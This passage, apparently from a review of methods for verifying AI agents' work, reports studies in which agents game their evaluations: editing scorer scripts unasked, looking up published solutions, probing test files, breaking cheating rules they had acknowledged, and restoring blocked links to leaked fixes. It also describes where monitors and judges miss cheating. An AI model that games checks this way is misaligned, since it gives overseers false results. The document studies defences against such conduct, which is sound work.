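### Where the ranking is open to dispute

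The survey ranks physical experiments below executable tests, although an agent can often edit a test file but cannot edit a film's conductivity. Ding and colleagues themselves call the physical-experiment tier the "empirical high-water mark for closed-loop validity".

They also rank learned verifiers above human experts, arguing that people are slow and that an agent can mislead them. Yet MiniMax's learned verifier for proofs became less reliable as training went on. By contrast, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes expert review as faithful and robust, and limited mainly by its cost.

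The quality of a particular check can matter more than its tier. For example, a careful programmer might well have caught many of the wrong patches that the automated attack got past SWE-bench Verified's tests. So the ranking is more useful for deciding what kind of check to build than for comparing two existing checks.

### Locking the scorer and hiding the data

When the score comes from running code, the evaluator can at least keep the agent away from the scorer and the test data. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what each precaution achieves. Their agents worked on three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The agents could edit files in a workspace that contained both the training and evaluation scripts.

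The researchers first ran scripted attacks designed to both change the evaluation script and read the test data during training. They then ran ordinary agents instructed only to improve the score.

| Protection | Scripted attack changes the score | Scripted attack reads test data | Ordinary agents' runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
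| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each protection closed one route and left the other fully open. The rates were the same for two language models, each tested in 120 scripted and 240 ordinary runs under each protection.

The zeros for tampering follow from the experiment's design. When Atinafu and Cohen locked the scorer, they calculated the score with a clean copy of the code outside the workspace and ignored the agent's own figure. Agents edited the scorer in half of the ordinary runs although nobody had asked them to, which is the more informative result. Any change to the evaluation script counted, so some edits may have been innocent. Each of the two agent designs supplied half of the runs, so one design could have made most of the edits.

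Locking the scorer so that the agent can't rewrite its score added a modest 25 to 31 percent to the median running time of ordinary agents. With both protections on, control runs in which the agent changed nothing took only about 2 percent longer.

Both models were small and old by 2026 standards, so the 50 percent figure is weak evidence about current agents. None of the ordinary agents tried to read the test data, but a more capable agent might, possibly through a separate process that the study's logging could miss. The protections also did not cover attempts to break out of the workspace. OpenAI's agents did break out of an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so a locked scorer also needs strong isolation.

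### Instructions not to cheat

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested whether a written rule can help prevent cheating. They ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. Each model attempted every task under three conditions: no rule about cheating, a plain instruction to solve the task legitimately, and a detailed warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

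A language model examined each of the 1,518 transcripts, a program searched them for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. Under the plain instruction, one model ended most of its runs without acting, so the analysis covers 1,495 transcripts.

| | No rule | Plain instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
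| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Cases of cheating by web search | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Cases of probing the test's own files or systems | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The warning nearly eliminated web searches for published solutions, but probing became slightly more common. Seven models that never probed when given no rule did so under the warning. Some of the cheating therefore seems to have shifted from searching to probing.

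The 33 percent figure comes from agents that had a web search tool and no rule against looking up the solution. Their searches therefore aren't evidence of disobedience, although their scores still overstated their ability. The 8.5 percent figure is better evidence of disobedience because it includes cases in which the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. This happened seven times under the warning.

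Stricter wording wasn't clearly better for every model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 of the 23 tasks honestly with no rule, 20 with the plain instruction and 14 with the warning. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's result by about four tasks, a little less than the drop from 20 to 14.

In *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions cut cheating from over 85 percent to as low as 1 percent. A warning helped much less in BaitBench, where the shortcut was in the data the agents had to study.

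### Blocking known shortcuts during training

Developers can also prevent a shortcut from earning reward during training. The Qwen team tried this on tasks built from real software projects, whose version history may contain the fix the agent is supposed to write.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team removed the obvious leaks, such as links to the online copy of the project. Later in training, the model learned to restore those links or download the project again. Agents need the internet to install software and read documentation, so the team could not cut it off. It blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a download tool, and told the agent why. The team says that this effectively eliminated the behaviour, but it bases this claim on its own inspection of transcripts and gives no rate.

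*The Verification Horizon* gives figures for a more elaborate version. A monitor reads everything the agent does in a run and penalises suspicious behaviour, such as searching for the original fix. At intervals, a reviewing agent examines recent runs for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. The team compared a model trained with the monitor with one trained without it, on three versions of SWE-bench:

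| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who judged progress by the tests alone would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

However, the monitor that shaped the model's behaviour also determined which passes counted as clean. If the model learned a trick that the monitor didn't recognise, the table would count the resulting passes as clean. An independent audit of the passes would show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

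Other developers have to find the same leaks again. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models retrieved a fix from a project's history, copied code from leftover build files and recovered the target function from a second copy of the source. The developers removed all three leaks and restored the protected test files before scoring.

### Attacking the checker before the agent does

Developers can block tricks that someone has already seen, and look for others by attacking their own checker. The survey by Ding and colleagues describes "hacker-fixer" loops, in which an adversary tries to pass without doing the task and a fixer then repairs the checker. Developers also have to confirm that correct solutions still pass, since a checker that rejects everything would withstand every attack.

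Such repairs can require few resources, as the automated repair loop for programming tasks showed. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite a checklist for benchmark design that reduced the overestimation of agents' performance on CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, by 33 percent. But a repair loop can close only the loopholes its attacker finds, so developers need to repeat it when a stronger agent becomes available.

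Changing what the checker looks at sometimes works better. The Qwen team trained models to build web pages, and at first a model judge scored each page from its code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. In a second version, software clicked buttons and filled in forms in a real browser, and the judge scored a recording of what happened alongside the code. Code length stayed stable, and the models scored higher on test tasks.

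### Independent replication

A second team that repeats an experiment can expose a lucky run or an undisclosed change. The team needs the code, and to reproduce a particular run it also needs the random seeds or a log of what the agent did. Ding and colleagues checked what the developers of 24 working research systems disclose. Twenty of the systems come with code, but only nine come with seeds or logs. The developers of sixteen disclose how they selected the reported results, and the developers of nine describe a method of checking that a result is new.

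One person did the main coding from the full papers, and a second rated ten of the systems from their abstracts alone. For those ten, the two agreed on released materials in 90 percent of cases, on novelty checks and result selection in 60 percent, and on the level of autonomy in 50 percent. The figures for code and seeds are therefore more reliable than the rest, although with only 24 systems in total, each system changes a figure by about four percentage points. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems whose results could be reproduced exactly may be below 38 percent.

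Nine of the systems feed their results into the next experiment. In seven of them, an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer determines the next experiment, and for an eighth, the released material doesn't show how the feedback works. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, uses a physical measurement to choose its next experiment.

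Rerunning the original code also reruns its bugs. If an evaluation script counts some test items twice, a replication with the same script will reproduce the wrong score. A team that writes its own script and collects fresh test data provides much stronger evidence, but this takes more work.

### Expert review

Experts can notice problems that no test looks for. NIST found agents that crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the weakness the task was about. AISI reads the transcripts of all the capability evaluations it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results, but reviewers can't know how much they have missed.

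The amount of cheating reviewers find depends on how they look for it. Kouremetis and colleagues report that earlier audits found cheating in only 0.3 to 3.4 percent of Cybench transcripts. Their own figures are much higher, partly because they defined cheating more broadly and used a baseline without any rule. Their model judge also missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, such as one command at step 200. A program that searched for suspicious commands caught some of the signs the judge missed.

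Reviewers also need to see the work behind a result. The survey cites an experiment in which people guided a coding agent but saw only what its program displayed. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults were in the program's internal logic and the display didn't show where. When the feedback drew on the code, the agent began to make progress again. A scientist who approves a finished chart without seeing the analysis is in a similar position.

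### Splitting a task

Because the tiers apply to single claims, a research team can divide a question so that strong checks cover as much of it as possible. For the claim that a new training method is better, a program can recompute the reported score from the saved model, and a locked workspace can keep the test data out of training. Hidden data and repeated runs can show whether the gain is larger than chance would produce. People then only have to judge whether the benchmark represents what they care about and whether the comparison was fair.

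*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies a similar division to AI alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. People chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for training methods to reduce one failure at a time. Many of these failures already have public benchmarks, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, so the agents had scores to improve.

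An agent with such a score could find a method that works only on that benchmark. The researchers therefore also tested the methods on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations run by the automated auditing tool Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods significantly reduced the targeted failures, and the improvement carried over to all three tests. The trained models also kept most of their general abilities.

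These tests check for the effects of gaming. A method that fits only one benchmark's questions would probably fail at least one test. The tests are less likely to reveal a weakness they all share. For example, a model that behaves well whenever a conversation resembles a test could pass every one. Ruling out score tampering requires other evidence, such as a locked scorer and a review of the agents' logs.

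The scores also don't show whether MASK measures the kinds of deception that matter most, or whether a model has failures that nobody has described yet. The paper contrasts its own task with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a forum post that attributes part of the difficulty to tasks that are "unsafe to verify". For example, the most direct way to test whether a model would abuse control of a power grid is to give it control of one. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence instead, and people have to decide how much is enough.

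### Is checking becoming the bottleneck?

Checking an answer usually takes less work than finding it. *The Verification Horizon* argues that coding agents have reversed this, because they can now easily produce complicated programs, while people struggle to tell whether those programs do what they wanted. This is partly because people often can't say fully what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. Training then widens the gap between what the checker measures and what people intended.

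The Qwen team wants a checker to be easy to run at scale, reflect the user's real intention, and resist gaming, but it argues that existing checkers each do only two of these. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover little of the intention. Model judges cover more of it but are easy to game. Experts judge the intention well and are hard to game, but they cannot review the huge number of attempts that training produces. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checkers as models improve.

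*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the costs of automating work and checking it. Computing power makes automation cheaper, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts make checking more expensive. The paper predicts that companies will respond by deploying unverified work rather than slowing down.

Users check some of an agent's work in the course of using it. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant, and had a model classify each reply as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20.0 percent of the replies were negative and only 3.5 percent were positive. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. Such feedback would help less with research agents, because scientists may take months to notice that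 a result is false, much longer than engineers take to notice that a program has crashed.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the difficulty of checking depends on the form of the answer, which people can often choose. If they require a formal proof, checking is easy even when finding the proof is extremely hard. In FrontierMath Erdős, for example, checking did not hold the models back. The Qwen team also points to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended. But a developer can ask the agent to supply a proof along with the code, rather than accept arbitrary programs.

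Checkers can also improve. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes software that uses a model to check several attempts by the same model at a long task, such as preparing a report or spreadsheet. Where the attempts disagree, the checker looks for evidence in the working files. It also challenges claims they all agree on, since every attempt may contain the same mistake. The checker learns from its failures without retraining the model, and advice from human experts gives it a useful start.

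This answer is convincing for questions that people can state precisely, but less so for the open-ended work the Qwen team has in mind. The benchmark used to develop *VeriHarness* grades answers against a rubric, so someone first had to write down what a good answer contains. For a research question that nobody has answered, writing that rubric can be a large part of the research.
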